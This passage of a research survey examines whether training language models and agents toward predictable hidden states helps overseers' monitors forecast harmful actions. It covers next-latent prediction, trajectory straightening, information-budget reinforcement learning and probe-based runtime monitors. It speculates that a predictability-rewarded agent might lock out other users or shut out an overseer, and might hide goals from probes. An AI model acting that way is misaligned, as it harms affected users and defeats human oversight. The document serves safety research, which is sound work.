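The first condition is that the model gives the correct probabilities for the next token. The second is that the dynamics model predicts the next state as well as possible from the full text. In a standard language model, the text determines the state completely, so this prediction has to be exact.

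The proof works backwards from the end of the text:

1. At position $T-1$, only one token remains. By the first condition, $h_{T-1}$ gives its correct probabilities, so $h_{T-1}$ is a belief state.
2. Now suppose that $h_{k+1}$ is a belief state, and start from $h_k$. The first condition gives the correct probability of each possible next token. For each of these tokens, the second condition gives the state $h_{k+1}$ that would follow. That state, by assumption, gives the correct probabilities for everything after it.
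3. Multiplying these probabilities gives

$$P(X_{k+1:T} \mid h_k) = P(X_{k+1} \mid h_k)\,P(X_{k+2:T} \mid h_{k+1}) = P(X_{k+1:T} \mid X_{1:k}).$$

So $h_k$ is also a belief state, and repeating the argument shows that the hidden state at every earlier position is one too. Predicting one step ahead is enough for the proof, and longer rollouts only give the network more to learn from.

The theorem assumes perfect training, which real models don't achieve. One experiment used taxi routes through Manhattan, where the possible continuations depend only on the current intersection and the destination. A model should therefore continue two routes in the same way if they have reached the same intersection and have the same destination. An ordinary model did this in 65% of cases and a NextLat model in 71%.

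The theorem shows that the information is present in the model's states, but not that overseers can read it with a linear probe. It also applies only to text like the training text. If developers later train the model to act as an agent, its behaviour changes, and its states may no longer summarise the past well enough to predict what it will do.

### How far ahead the forecasts reach

NextLat's dynamics model receives the next token as input, so its forecasts don't predict what the agent will choose. If the disk-cleaning agent is equally likely to move the backup or delete it, even a perfect belief state can only give odds of 50–50. This uncertainty grows quickly. If every token were a choice between two equally likely options, there would be about a million possible continuations after 20 tokens.

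When the tokens are known, a dynamics model can forecast hidden states much further ahead than it was trained to. Teoh and colleagues showed this with a puzzle in which each token rearranges five objects and the model has to track their order. They trained on sequences of 12 tokens, with forecasts only one step ahead. In testing, the dynamics model took over after the first token and was still more than 95% accurate on sequences of 36 tokens, a length at which the language model itself failed. Forecasts may be less reliable in settings without the puzzle's exact rules, such as a company's server.

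A second test used TinyStories, a dataset of simple synthetic stories, and didn't supply the tokens in between. After training, the researchers froze each model and fitted 20 linear probes to its hidden states, one for each distance from 1 to 20 tokens ahead. Probes on NextLat's states predicted the next token about as well as probes on an ordinary model's, and predicted distant tokens better, up to 20 tokens ahead. This held whether NextLat had trained on forecasts of one step or eight. Models trained to predict several tokens at once, without predicting hidden states, did worse at the next token, and their probes lost accuracy quickly with distance. The researchers report only differences from the ordinary model, so the results don't show how accurate the 20-token predictions were.

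The third test measures how long the dynamics model can stand in for the full model. Starting from the current state, the dynamics model picks a token, predicts the next state, and repeats. The full model then checks the draft all at once and accepts tokens up to the first one it rejects. This technique, called speculative decoding, speeds up text generation. The table shows the average number of tokens accepted per draft, excluding the first, which the full model picks. Drafts were two to ten tokens long, and the researchers used the length that generated each kind of text fastest.

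| Kind of text | Trained one step ahead | Trained two steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.52 | 4.59 |
| Books | 3.64 | 4.86 |
| Mathematics | 2.72 | 3.94 |
| Code | 2.66 | 2.83 |

On Wikipedia text, a dynamics model trained to predict two steps ahead drafted an average of 4.59 acceptable tokens. Results were weakest on code, the text most similar to an agent's commands. A model trained to predict four extra tokens directly did better on code, averaging 3.68 acceptable tokens.

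The full model accepts or rejects each drafted token at random, with odds that depend on the probability it assigns to that token. Accepted tokens become part of the text, so acceptance doesn't show that the model would have written the same thing without the draft. A high acceptance rate means that the two models choose tokens with similar probabilities. An overseer could use this by running many drafts from one state and counting how many lead to a deletion. Teoh and colleagues used drafts only to speed up generation. The horizon is also very short, since five tokens take about a tenth of a second at the speed of Qwen3-8B in the *AERIC* tests.

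### Keeping states near a straight line

Semantic Tube Prediction makes states more predictable without training a dynamics model. Huang, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *Semantic Tube Prediction*, choose three random positions $s < r < t$ in a text and penalise the angle between the change from $s$ to $r$ and the change from $r$ to $t$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{STP}} = 1 - \cos(h_r - h_s,\; h_t - h_r).$$

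They add this to the next-token loss, usually with a weight $\lambda$ between 0.01 and 0.08. The formula is the same as for temporal straightening, but the three states can be many tokens apart.

The method assumes that if a model made no errors, its states would follow a path that is almost straight over short stretches. Huang and colleagues call this the Geodesic Hypothesis. Next-token training requires each state to lead to the right token, but many different states can do that, so the actual states can deviate from the ideal path. The penalty treats sideways movement as noise. If the hypothesis holds and the penalty falls to zero, the states stay within a narrow tube around the ideal path.

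In practice, the penalty stayed far from zero when Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B to turn English descriptions into search patterns. It was about 1.4 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.6 with $\lambda = 0.08$, which correspond to angles of about 114° and 66°. The first result is close to the average of 1.5 that entirely unrelated states would produce. Huang and colleagues compare it to Brownian motion, a random walk, but a random walk would average 1.0 because each change is unrelated to the last. After ordinary fine-tuning, each final-layer state therefore gives very little information about the direction of the next change. With the penalty, it gives a rough direction but still no distance.

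Forecasts should also get worse as the model writes its own text, because small errors build up. In the theoretical analysis, the tube widens, with its radius growing with the square root of the number of steps. Huang and colleagues tested the effect on task performance but didn't measure how many steps ahead a forecaster could predict the states.

### From one reasoning step to the next

*Semantic Step Prediction* (Yuan, 2026) applies the same penalty only at the boundaries between reasoning steps. Each training text has a special marker after the question and after every step of the solution. If $z_k$ is the hidden state at the marker after step $k$, the penalty applies to the angle between $z_k - z_{k-1}$ and $z_{k+1} - z_k$. The path of hidden states can bend freely within a step, as long as the states at the markers form a nearly straight line.

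The forecaster extends the latest change by $m$ steps:

$$\hat z_{k+m} = z_k + m\,(z_k - z_{k-1}).$$

The forecast is unconditional because it needs two past states but no information about the coming text. Yuan fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on competition problems and tested the forecasts on 3,400 worked solutions. The table gives the squared error divided by the squared length of the actual state, so always predicting a state of all zeros would score 1.

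| Training | One reasoning step ahead | Three reasoning steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.955 | 5.688 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.600 | 2.797 |
| Penalty at random tokens | 0.226 | 0.836 |
| Penalty at step boundaries | 0.006 | 0.093 |

The penalty at step boundaries made one-step forecasts 168 times more accurate than in the original model, compared with 4 times for random tokens. The same method made forecasts 335 times more accurate in Llama-3.2-1B and 39 times more accurate in a general-purpose Qwen model. The path still curves slightly. A small network trained to correct for this reduced the error at three steps to 0.008.

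Yuan passed the predicted and actual states through the model's output layer to check whether both gave the same most probable next token. With straight-line forecasts, they did in 93.4% of cases one step ahead, 71.1% two steps ahead and 34.1% three steps ahead. For the original model, the figures were 19.1%, 10.1% and 8.3%.

These are the longest unconditional forecasts of states by any of these methods, since one reasoning step can be a whole paragraph, but they may reveal little about what the model will conclude. The forecaster predicts the state at the end of a step before seeing any of that step's text, with an error of only 0.6%, so the content of the step must have very little effect on most of that state. The penalty may have produced states that are easy to extrapolate because they mainly encode the problem and the step number. Such states could also pass another of Yuan's tests,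 in which the forecast was closer to the correct state than to the other steps' states 92.2% of the time. The output test covers only one token, the first of the step after the forecast.

Straightness also barely indicated whether a step was correct. With the step-boundary penalty, a score based on how sharply the path bends detected errors with an AUROC of 0.564, compared with 0.509 in the original model, so an overseer who treated every bend as a warning would do little better than guessing. The solutions were all mathematical, and the model read them instead of writing its own. For an agent, markers would naturally go between commands, where each result can change what the agent does next.

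### Limiting the distance from the line

Penalties on angles don't limit how far a state can be from the line. ControlJEPA, which Nguyen, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *ControlJEPA*, propose, limits that distance directly. It takes a segment of text and draws a line from the hidden state at its start to the one at its end. For each state in between, let $e_t$ be the part of its displacement from the start that is perpendicular to the line, and let $v$ be the full displacement from start to end. The method measures

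$$V_t = \frac{\lVert e_t \rVert^2}{\lVert v \rVert^2}.$$

Dividing by the squared length of the line stops the network from reducing $V_t$ just by shrinking all its states. In control theory, a quantity like this is called a Lyapunov function. Engineers use such functions to prove that a system stays near a target. The condition here is

$$V_{t+1} \le \gamma V_t + \tau,$$

with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 and $\tau$ at least 0. At each step, the old deviation must shrink by the factor $\gamma$, but a small new deviation $\tau$ is allowed. Since $V$ is zero at the start, it can be at most $\tau$ after one step, $\tau + \gamma\tau$ after two, and never more than $\tau/(1-\gamma)$. If $\gamma = 0.95$ and $\tau = 0.01$, for example, the limit is 0.2, so no state can be further from the line than about 45% of its length.

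The Lyapunov loss penalises violations of this condition. Nguyen and colleagues don't try to eliminate them, because states confined to a line can produce only a narrow range of outputs. In one test, lowering $\gamma$ from 0.95 to 0.8 cut accuracy from 87% to 29%. They therefore apply the penalty gently and prove a weaker limit, on the average deviation:

$$\bar V \le \frac{\tau + \mathcal{L}_{\text{Lyap}}}{1-\gamma}.$$

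This limit is very loose in practice. The loss settled near 0.69 during training, so with $\gamma = 0.95$ the formula allows an average distance from the line of about 3.7 times the line's length, even if $\tau$ is zero. The proof also covers only training text. But when the model wrote answers to new problems, its measured states stayed closer to the line, and at a steadier distance from it, than after ordinary fine-tuning or Semantic Tube Prediction.

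The horizon is the length of the segment, but an overseer watching a run can't draw the line until the segment ends, because drawing it requires the final state. The method also doesn't control how quickly the state moves along the line, so even a narrow tube wouldn't show when the agent will reach a particular point.

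## What happens when an agent can change its behaviour to become easier to predict?

A language model training on fixed text can make its hidden states more predictable only by improving the predictor or changing the states. An agent affects what happens next, so it can also avoid situations that are hard to predict. In simulations, agents trained to do this overtook less, kept further behind other cars, walked around slippery floors and switched off moving obstacles. But they weren't always more cautious, and on a roundabout they learned to drive through fast. Most of the studies measured predictability with a model that was part of the agent's own training, so their results are weak evidence that an outside overseer could predict what the agent will do.

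Suppose the disk-cleaning agent loses some reward whenever its next state differs from the predicted one. It could learn more about how the server behaves, which would improve the predictions and should help an overseer too. It could stop tracking which users are logged in, so its state no longer changes when they come and go, but the overseer may need that information. Or it could work only in folders that nobody else is using, which changes what the agent does.

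### A price on unpredicted information

Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *Robust Predictable Control*, developed a method that allows all three changes. Robust Predictable Control, or RPC, trains three networks together:

1. An encoder $\phi(z_t \mid o_t)$ turns the observation $o_t$ into a probability distribution over internal states, and the agent draws its state $z_t$ from it.
2. A latent dynamics model $m(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t)$ predicts the distribution of the next state from the present state and action.
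3. A policy $\pi(a_t \mid z_t)$ chooses the action. It receives only the internal state, so anything the encoder leaves out can't influence the action.

At the next step, the agent makes a new observation and draws a new state. The method measures how much information the observation added beyond the prediction:

$$c_{t+1} = \log \phi(z_{t+1} \mid o_{t+1}) - \log m(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t).$$

With base-2 logarithms, the penalty is measured in bits. It is 3 bits when the encoder makes a state eight times as probable as the prediction did, and zero when the two probabilities are equal. The penalty for a single draw can be negative, but the average can't.

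In practice, both networks output a bell curve for each number in the state. If the two curves have the same spread $\sigma$ and centres $\mu$ and $\hat\mu$, the KL divergence between them is $(\mu - \hat\mu)^2 / 2\sigma^2$ nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). This is the squared prediction error that world models such as LeWorldModel are trained to minimise, divided by $2\sigma^2$.

RPC then subtracts the cost from the agent's reward:

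$$\tilde r_t = r_t - \lambda\, c_{t+1}.$$

Developers set a limit on the average number of bits, and training adjusts the penalty per bit, $\lambda$, until the agent's average stays within that limit. Unlike LeWorldModel's prediction loss, this penalty is part of the reward, so it influences which actions the agent learns to take.

Over a whole run, the expected total of these penalties is an upper limit on the mutual information between observations and internal states, which measures how much information the states contain about the observations. Earlier methods also limited this information, but they compared each state with a fixed distribution, so the agent was penalised for the same fact at every step, even if it could have predicted the fact from the step before.

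Collapse would reduce the penalty to zero, but the policy would then act without information about its surroundings and earn little on most tasks. The agent therefore has reason to keep information in its state only if it adds more to the task reward than to the penalty. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, an agent with a budget of 10 bits used 10 of the 50 numbers in its state, and one with a budget of 0.3 bits used only two. An overseer's probe would find very little to read in such a state, and a quantity that matters for safety but not for reward would probably be among the first dropped.

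### Driving and walking on a budget

Eysenbach and colleagues tested how the budget affects behaviour in two driving simulations. Both rewarded the agent for driving down the road as quickly as possible without a collision. In one, the agent could overtake by moving into the oncoming lane. Agents with smaller budgets overtook fewer cars, probably because overtaking requires precise and current information about where the other cars are.

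In the other simulation, the agent had to stay in its lane. An agent limited to 0.1 bits kept a larger distance from the car in front, although nobody had rewarded it for doing so. The number of bits per observation rose when another car was within 15 metres, and by staying more than 30 metres back, the agent avoided situations that would have used up its budget. A walking robot similarly learned to take longer steps, because it needed the most information each time a foot touched the ground.

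RPC also earned more reward than earlier methods when using little information. On the Walker task, where a two-legged robot must walk forward, it achieved a return (total reward per run) of 3,562 with 0.3 bits per observation. A recurrent network that also limits information reached 1,978, and two methods that compress each observation separately reached about 530. This comparison shows that prediction helps an agent act well on little information, but it doesn't measure how well anyone could forecast the robot's movements.

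Later results suggest that a smaller information budget does not always make an agent more predictable. In *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization*, Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues (2023) ran a version of RPC without a learned encoder and estimated how uncertain the robot's next position and speed were, given its current position, speed and action. On HalfCheetah, the agent with a budget of 2 bits was slightly less predictable than the one with 5.

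Eysenbach and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that policies that use few bits often earn less reward on the tasks they were trained for. They think this is probably unavoidable. For example, a driver who avoids overtaking takes longer to reach the destination.

### Acting on predictions instead of observations

An RPC agent can keep acting for a while without observing anything. It predicts its next state, chooses an action from the prediction, and repeats. An overseer with a copy of the latent dynamics model and the policy could simulate the same loop to get an unconditional forecast of what the agent will do.

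Eysenbach and colleagues prove a limit on how much reward the agent loses by acting on predicted states:

$$\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{predicted}}] \ge \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{observed}}] - R_{\max}\sqrt{C/2}.$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the highest return that any run can achieve, and $C$ is the information budget for a whole run, in nats. If rewards are never negative, the proof takes three steps:

1. Compare the distribution of runs in which states come from the encoder with the distribution in which they come from the latent dynamics model. Everything else is the same, so the divergence between the two is just the expected total of the costs, which is at most $C$.
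2. By a standard result called Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event can then differ by at most $\sqrt{C/2}$ between the two kinds of run.
3. Returns lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, so the expected returns can differ by at most $R_{\max}\sqrt{C/2}$.

The limit is uninformative once $C$ reaches 2. The square root is then 1, so the formula only guarantees that the agent won't lose more than the maximum return, which is true of any agent. Eysenbach and colleagues point out that this happens at very low information rates. With a discount factor of 0.99, which gives a run an effective length of 100 steps, the rate has to stay below 0.02 nats per step. The Walker agent's 0.3 bits per step is about 0.21 nats, ten times too much. $C$ is then about 21, and the formula allows a loss of more than three times the maximum return.

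The second step of the proof is more relevant to an overseer than the result about reward. It applies to any event in the agent's actions, such as a command to delete the backup. If a simulation starts from the agent's actual state, the chance of that command in the simulation differs from the true chance by at most $\sqrt{C/2}$. To guarantee accuracy within 10 percentage points, $C$ could be at most 0.02 nats for the entire run. $C$ is that low only for agents that hardly react to anything they observe, so the guarantee is useful only for them.

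Simulated forecasts may be much better than this worst case. In one experiment, Eysenbach and colleagues removed observations at random and let the agent fill the gaps with its own predictions. When many observations were missing, RPC agents got higher rewards than ordinary agents that used a separately trained model, on both HalfCheetah and Walker. The predicted states were therefore good enough to act on, but the agent might have acted differently if it had seen the missing observations.

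### Rewarding predictable movement

Jarne Ornia and colleagues penalise unpredictability in the world around the agent instead of in its internal states. Their method, Predictability-Aware Reinforcement Learning (PARL), maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] - k\,\bar h,$$

where $\bar h$ is the entropy rate, the average uncertainty about the next situation given the present one, and $k$ sets the strength of the penalty.

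PARL's agents found several ways to reduce the entropy rate:

- In a grid world with a slippery area, where the robot had a 35% chance of spinning in a random direction, they took the longer path around it. Ordinary agents went through.
- In a grid world with moving obstacles, they first went to a switch that stopped the obstacles, although using it reduced the reward for reaching the goal from 1 to 0.95.
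- On a simulated highway, they slowed down and stopped overtaking.
- On a roundabout, they drove at a constant high speed, because the roundabout was the main source of unpredictability and this got them out of it soonest.

On the highway, the strongest penalty reduced average speed by about 10% compared with PPO, a standard training method. The agents earned less reward per step but slightly more per run, because their runs lasted longer. The roundabout results show that this caution was a side effect of the penalty, which makes agents drive carefully only when careful driving is the easiest to predict.

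The switch that turns off obstacles is a more worrying example. It is harmless in a grid world, but on a company's server, most of the unpredictability comes from other programs and people. The same incentive could lead the disk-cleaning agent to stop other users' jobs or lock them out of a folder while it works. It could also lead the agent to shut out an overseer whose occasional interruptions are hard to predict. None of these experiments included a person the agent could exclude, so whether this would happen is an open question.

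PARL also leaves out uncertainty about which action the agent will choose, because it trains on the uncertainty that remains once the action is known instead of the full entropy rate. In a deterministic world, this quantity is zero for every policy, including one that chooses at random. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that some deterministic policy minimises both quantities, but an agent that also pursues reward may not learn one. File commands on a server nearly always do what they are supposed to, so a penalty like this would do little to affect whether the agent moves the backup or deletes it.

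The table shows the results for three simulated robots that always took their preferred action. In most cases, returns varied by more than 1,000 points between runs, so a small difference means little.

| Penalty weight $k$ | Ant: return | Ant: entropy rate | Walker: return | Walker: entropy rate | HalfCheetah: return | HalfCheetah: entropy rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (PPO) | 3,014 | 0.52 | 3,145 | 0.74 | 5,192 | 0.82 |
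| 0.05 | 3,185 | 0.27 | 3,414 | −0.16 | 5,116 | 0.27 |
| 0.25 | 1,612 | −4.77 | 1,794 | −1.51 | 5,687 | −0.37 |
| 0.5 | 1,218 | −6.44 | 1,212 | −1.98 | 4,463 | −0.97 |

The entropy rate here is the average logarithm of the squared prediction error, so it can be negative. For Ant, a four-legged robot, the drop from 0.52 to −6.44 means the typical squared error fell by a factor of about 1,000. But the robot had probably become predictable by barely moving, since it earned only about 1.2 points per step, and the standard version of this task gives one point per step just for staying upright.

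### Predicting actions from past actions

Saanum, Éltető and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors*, reward the agent when its actions are easy to predict from its previous actions alone. A separate network $q$ sees the last $\tau$ actions, but not the agent's state or surroundings, and the reward becomes

$$\tilde r_t = r_t - \alpha\big(\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) - \log q(a_t \mid a_{t-\tau}, \dots, a_{t-1})\big),$$

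where $s_t$ is the situation. The agent loses reward when its own policy makes an action much more probable than $q$ did. This puts the pressure on the agent's choice, which PARL's penalty leaves out, and $q$ is closer to an outside observer because it has no access to the agent's internals.

Saanum and colleagues point out two ways for the agent to raise this reward. It can seek out situations where its actions will be regular, for example by moving back and forth between the same few states. It can also act in ways that signal what it will do next. Such signals would be useful to an overseer as long as they stayed reliable.

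The agent simplified its movements. It held some of a robot's joints at a constant setting for the whole run and switched others between two extremes, so it used fewer of the robot's abilities. On the hopper, cheetah and walker tasks, it achieved about 75% of the return of a sister method, which measures regularity with an ordinary file-compression program. The sister method learned faster than standard training on most tasks and often ended with higher returns, so a preference for simple behaviour doesn't always reduce performance.

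To test the forecasts, the researchers had the agent take 15 actions and used $q$ to generate the rest of the run from them. On most tasks, the generated actions earned more reward than those from forecasters without memory. On a swimming task, random actions did better than the generated ones until the researchers increased the number of initial actions to 25. Since the researchers measured only reward, the results don't show how closely the generated actions matched what the agent would have done. Walking and running are also repetitive, unlike most jobs on a server.

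### Networks that predict their own activity

A network that only classifies inputs can't choose what it will see, so it has to adapt its states or the predictor. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, gave such networks a second task. The output layer has to give both the class of the input and an estimate $\hat a$ of the $n$ activations $a$ in a chosen hidden layer:

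$$\mathcal{L} = w_c \mathcal{L}_c + \frac{w_s}{n}\lVert \hat a - a \rVert^2.$$

$\mathcal{L}_c$ is the ordinary classification loss, and the weights $w_c$ and $w_s$ set the importance of each task. There is no stop-gradient, so training can also make the activations easier to estimate.

The researchers expected networks to become simpler, and measured their simplicity in two ways after removing the extra outputs. One was the spread of the weights in the final layer, because weights close to zero have little effect. The other was the real log canonical threshold (RLCT), which estimates how many parameters effectively matter near the trained solution. The RLCT is low if many weights can change together without raising the loss.

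They tested networks on recognising handwritten digits (MNIST), recognising objects in small photographs (CIFAR-10), and judging whether film reviews are positive (IMDB). Both measures fell on all three tasks, and the RLCT generally fell further as the weight on self-modelling increased. Accuracy changed little in most networks and rose slightly on the film reviews.

However, small networks (64 or 128 hidden units) failed to learn the digits task properly when the self-modelling weight was high (20 or 50), presumably because the second task interfered with the first. Ordinary networks were close to 100% accurate on the digits. The RLCT values of those failed networks were also meaningless, since the measure assumes that training has found a minimum of the loss.

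These networks estimate activations from the same pass through the network, so they don't forecast anything. In the networks for digits and film reviews, the hidden layer feeds directly into the output layer, which could in principle achieve zero error by copying its input. The experiments therefore show that this kind of training simplifies a network's weights, but not that its future states or its behaviour become easier to predict.

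### Predictable to whom?

Premakumar and colleagues argue that self-modelling networks should also be easier for others to predict, but they didn't test this. A web summary of their work nevertheless states as fact that the simplification from self-modelling makes networks easier to predict. A post about the study, *self prediction acts as an emergent regularizer*, says only that such agents may be easier to predict. Tomaszewski (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, trains networks to predict what happens when parts of them are removed, which also tests self-prediction rather than prediction by others.

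Research on language models gives a reason to distinguish a model's ability to predict itself from overseers' ability to predict it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses an experiment in which models fine-tuned to predict their own behaviour did better than other models fine-tuned to predict them. If a model's advantage comes from access to its internal representations, training can improve its self-predictions without helping anyone who lacks that access. Self-prediction is also still unreliable. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) asked models questions with checkable answers, such as whether a particular edit to the prompt would change their final answer, and found systematic errors.

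Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024) ran the closest test with outside observers, in *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*. They gave some image classifiers an "attention schema" by training them to predict their own attention scores, which control how much each part of an image influences the result. Other networks then had to tell real records of a classifier's scores from scrambled ones. They were right 71% to 81% of the time when the classifier had an attention schema and 53% to 55% when it didn't, where guessing would give 50%.

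Self-prediction may not be the cause, because the networks with a schema also had a component that the other networks lacked, which set some attention scores to zero. The resulting pattern of zeros could make scrambling easier to notice. A fairer comparison would keep this component in both groups and remove only the self-prediction task from one. Recognising a scrambled record is also much easier than forecasting what a network will do.

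Farrell and colleagues came closer to forecasting with a game in which two networks coloured the same image at the same time and lost reward when they chose the same pixels. Pairs in which both networks had a schema earned an average of 2.04, compared with 1.91 for mixed pairs and 1.76 for pairs without one. In the mixed pairs, the network without a schema gradually coloured more pixels, and Farrell and colleagues suggest it had learned to predict its partner. But the partner was colouring very few pixels by then, so it would have been easy to avoid even if its choices were unpredictable.

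## Does training for predictability make monitors more accurate?

Training a model to predict ahead can help a monitor read what the model is tracking, but the most direct evidence comes from a toy experiment. Nobody appears to have shown that this training helps a monitor foresee a harmful act. In robotics, several monitors predict a later state and check it for signs of failure. The clearest gains came from a forecaster that researchers trained separately from the robot's controller. Developers can also leave a model unchanged and build a monitor that takes the model's earlier states into account.

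### A hidden position on a grid

The most direct test of this idea so far is a small experiment that a researcher posted on an internet forum in 2026. Small transformers, the type of network behind language models, moved around a grid. They received their own moves and the pattern of walls around them, but never their position. Different cells can have the same walls, so a model could locate itself only by combining its past moves with the walls it had encountered.

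The researcher compared a model trained on plain next-token prediction with three models trained to predict more than the next token. One used next-latent prediction (NextLat), which adds a loss for predicting the next hidden state, and the other two predicted several tokens at once. The researcher then froze each model and fitted a linear probe to read the current cell from the hidden state. The probe's accuracy was about 0.71 on the plain model and about 0.95 on the other three.

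For the comparison to work, the model had to need earlier inputs to determine the position. If the current input includes the position, every model's state contains it and every probe can detect it. This problem spoiled the researcher's first few task designs. Many things an overseer wants to know about an agent are also missing from the current input, such as an instruction the user gave many steps earlier.

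Two checks make the result more convincing. The plain model's state might have contained the position in a form that a linear probe can't read, so the researcher also tried a strong nonlinear probe. It couldn't recover the position either, which suggests that the look-ahead models' states contained more information, not just the same information in a more readable form. The researcher then made the models four times larger. The linear probe did worse on the larger plain model, so the gap between the plain and look-ahead models widened.

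Even the plain model's score was well above zero, which fits the theory in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024) that ordinary training already leads models towards belief states. The plain model could also look up its earlier moves when it needed them, so training to look ahead may have changed where the model stores its position more than whether it can work it out. Either change would have the same effect on a monitor that reads only the latest state.

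The experiment gives less support to training for predictable states in particular. NextLat did no better than training the model to predict several tokens, which puts no loss on hidden states. NextLat's states were much more compact, but this did not make monitors more robust or let them need less compute, as the researcher had hoped. The monitor for the model with the most spread-out states needed the fewest dimensions.

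The researcher also warns that the result is not evidence about deception or hidden goals. A model needs its position to navigate a grid, so training it to predict ahead favours keeping that position in its state. But a model may have an incentive not to represent a hidden goal openly, and training it to predict ahead does not favour exposing that goal. The method also needs labelled examples, which are easy to produce on a grid but hard to produce for most of what overseers worry about.

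Training seems to affect what a probe can detect in real language models too. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability in Transformers*, measured how well linear probes on the middle layers judge the quality of a model's individual token choices. Across 13 models, controlling for the model's confidence in its output and the size of its activations removed an average of 57.7% of the probes' signal. How much remained depended on the model's architecture and training recipe. A version of the grid experiment with real agents would need a similar control, since a probe adds little if the output probabilities already give the same warning.

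### Reading the present or forecasting an act

The grid probe read the agent's current position, not its next move. An agent's position rules out some moves, such as walking through a wall, but doesn't determine which of the remaining moves it will choose. Similarly, a probe might correctly detect from the disk-cleaning agent's state that the user has forbidden changes to the backup folder, but that doesn't predict a deletion, because the agent may well obey.

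A probe that accurately reads the model's current state could still prevent harm if a checkpoint holds each command before it runs. The system would compare the command with the permission that the probe reads and block it if the two conflict. The checkpoint provides time to respond, so the monitor doesn't need to forecast anything. The researcher suggests this use and proposes a simulated tool-using agent as the next test, in which the probe would read permissions and the source of each instruction. Checking each command this way works less well when harm builds up over many commands that each look acceptable.

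The closest evidence on forecasting is the TinyStories test by Teoh and colleagues, in which NextLat did better than training to predict several tokens at once. It did not do better on the grid. The two kinds of training may therefore be equally good for reading a model's current state but differ for forecasting, although the different results could also come from the tasks, since one test used a grid and the other used children's stories.

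### Rolling a latent dynamics model forward

An overseer who kept NextLat's latent dynamics model after training could use it to look ahead:

1. Start from the agent's present hidden state $h_t$.
2. Use the language model's output layer to turn the state into token probabilities, and draw a token.
3. Give the state and the token to the dynamics model, which predicts the next state.
4. Apply a probe $g$ for the dangerous property to the predicted state.
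5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the simulation reaches the horizon $L$, then run more simulations from $h_t$.

With $N$ simulations and a probe threshold $\tau$, the estimated risk is the share of simulations in which the probe's score reaches the threshold at least once:

$$r_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\Big[\max_{1 \le k \le L} g\big(\hat h^{(i)}_{t+k}\big) \ge \tau\Big].$$

If 30 of 200 simulations contain a state that the probe reads as "deleting the backup", the estimated risk is 15%.

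The main obstacle is how far ahead the model can predict, since NextLat's drafts stayed usable for only about five tokens. Simulating an agent would also require generating the server's responses, which the agent doesn't control. Finally, predicted states contain errors, so a probe trained on real states may give wrong results on them.

No known language-model monitor works this way, although one may exist. The closest monitors forecast harm directly from a real state. *AERIC* does this at every token, and *ForeSight* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) does it from the hidden state just after a model has produced its first token. *ForeSight* picks out the numbers in each layer that best separate harmful from harmless responses, averages those that behave alike, and passes the result to a small classifier. On five sets of prompts, it scored an F1 of 0.64 to 0.79 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.72 to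 0.83 for Qwen3-8B. When it was trained on one set and tested on the other four, the average for Llama fell to between 0.42 and 0.59. A monitor that simulates ahead would have to beat direct forecasts like these to justify its extra computation.

The robotics work closest to the proposal is *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning*, by Liu, Dass and colleagues (2023). They trained a robot's policy and a latent dynamics model together, so that both use the same internal states. While the robot works, the monitor simulates 200 futures of ten steps each. It checks whether the predicted states look unfamiliar, and a classifier estimates whether they lead to failure. They trained the classifier on the moments just before a human had stepped in, so they didn't need to let the robot fail. If either check signals a problem, the monitor asks a human to watch.

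After three rounds of training, the robot and human together succeeded in 83% to 100% of attempts on four assembly and packing tasks. With ThriftyDAgger, an earlier method that doesn't simulate futures, they succeeded in 58% to 88%, with the same number of human interventions. But the two methods also differ in how they learn what counts as risky. The researchers tested their monitor without the check for unfamiliar states and without the failure classifier, but not without the simulation. The results therefore don't show how much the simulation contributed, or whether it mattered that the policy and the dynamics model were trained together.

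*ContactGuard* (Zheng, Johnson-Roberson and Zhi, 2026) did isolate the benefit of looking ahead. Its monitor runs half a second before a robot's gripper closes on an object. A latent dynamics model uses the robot's planned actions to simulate the next 30 steps, ending half a second after the gripper closes. A linear probe then estimates the chance of a failed grasp from the last predicted state. The researchers also trained the probe on predicted states, which avoids the mismatch that training on real states would create. The table compares the probe's AUROC with that of probes that didn't use the simulation, over 50 real grasps per task.

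| Object | Present state only | Present state and planned actions | Predicted state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 0.829 | 0.875 | 0.960 |
| Box | 0.843 | 0.963 | 0.966 |
| Pencil | 0.833 | 0.833 | 0.930 |
| Towel | 0.862 | 0.898 | 0.904 |

Probes that read the predicted state were more accurate than probes that read the present state on all four tasks. But for the box and the towel, nearly all of the gain disappeared once the present-state probe also received the planned actions. The simulation itself clearly helped only with the cup and the pencil, probably because the dynamics model learned from many unlabelled recordings how the scene changes, while the probes had only about 250 labelled grasps per task.

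This is good evidence that a forecast can improve a monitor when the next actions are known. It isn't evidence that training agents to be predictable makes monitors more accurate, because the robot's policy was a separate network, which the researchers left unchanged. They also kept the image encoder fixed, so training didn't make the states easier to predict.

Results for the monitor in *ReAP* suggest that learning to predict states isn't enough by itself. Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) first trained a detector to judge from camera images whether a robot is failing. They then trained a second network to predict the detector's internal state after the robot's planned actions, and applied the detector to that prediction. Their main score is the average of two numbers. The first is the average share of a failed run that remains at the first alarm, counted as zero if the failure is missed.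 The second is the share of successful runs with no false alarm. A monitor that never raises an alarm therefore scores 0.5.

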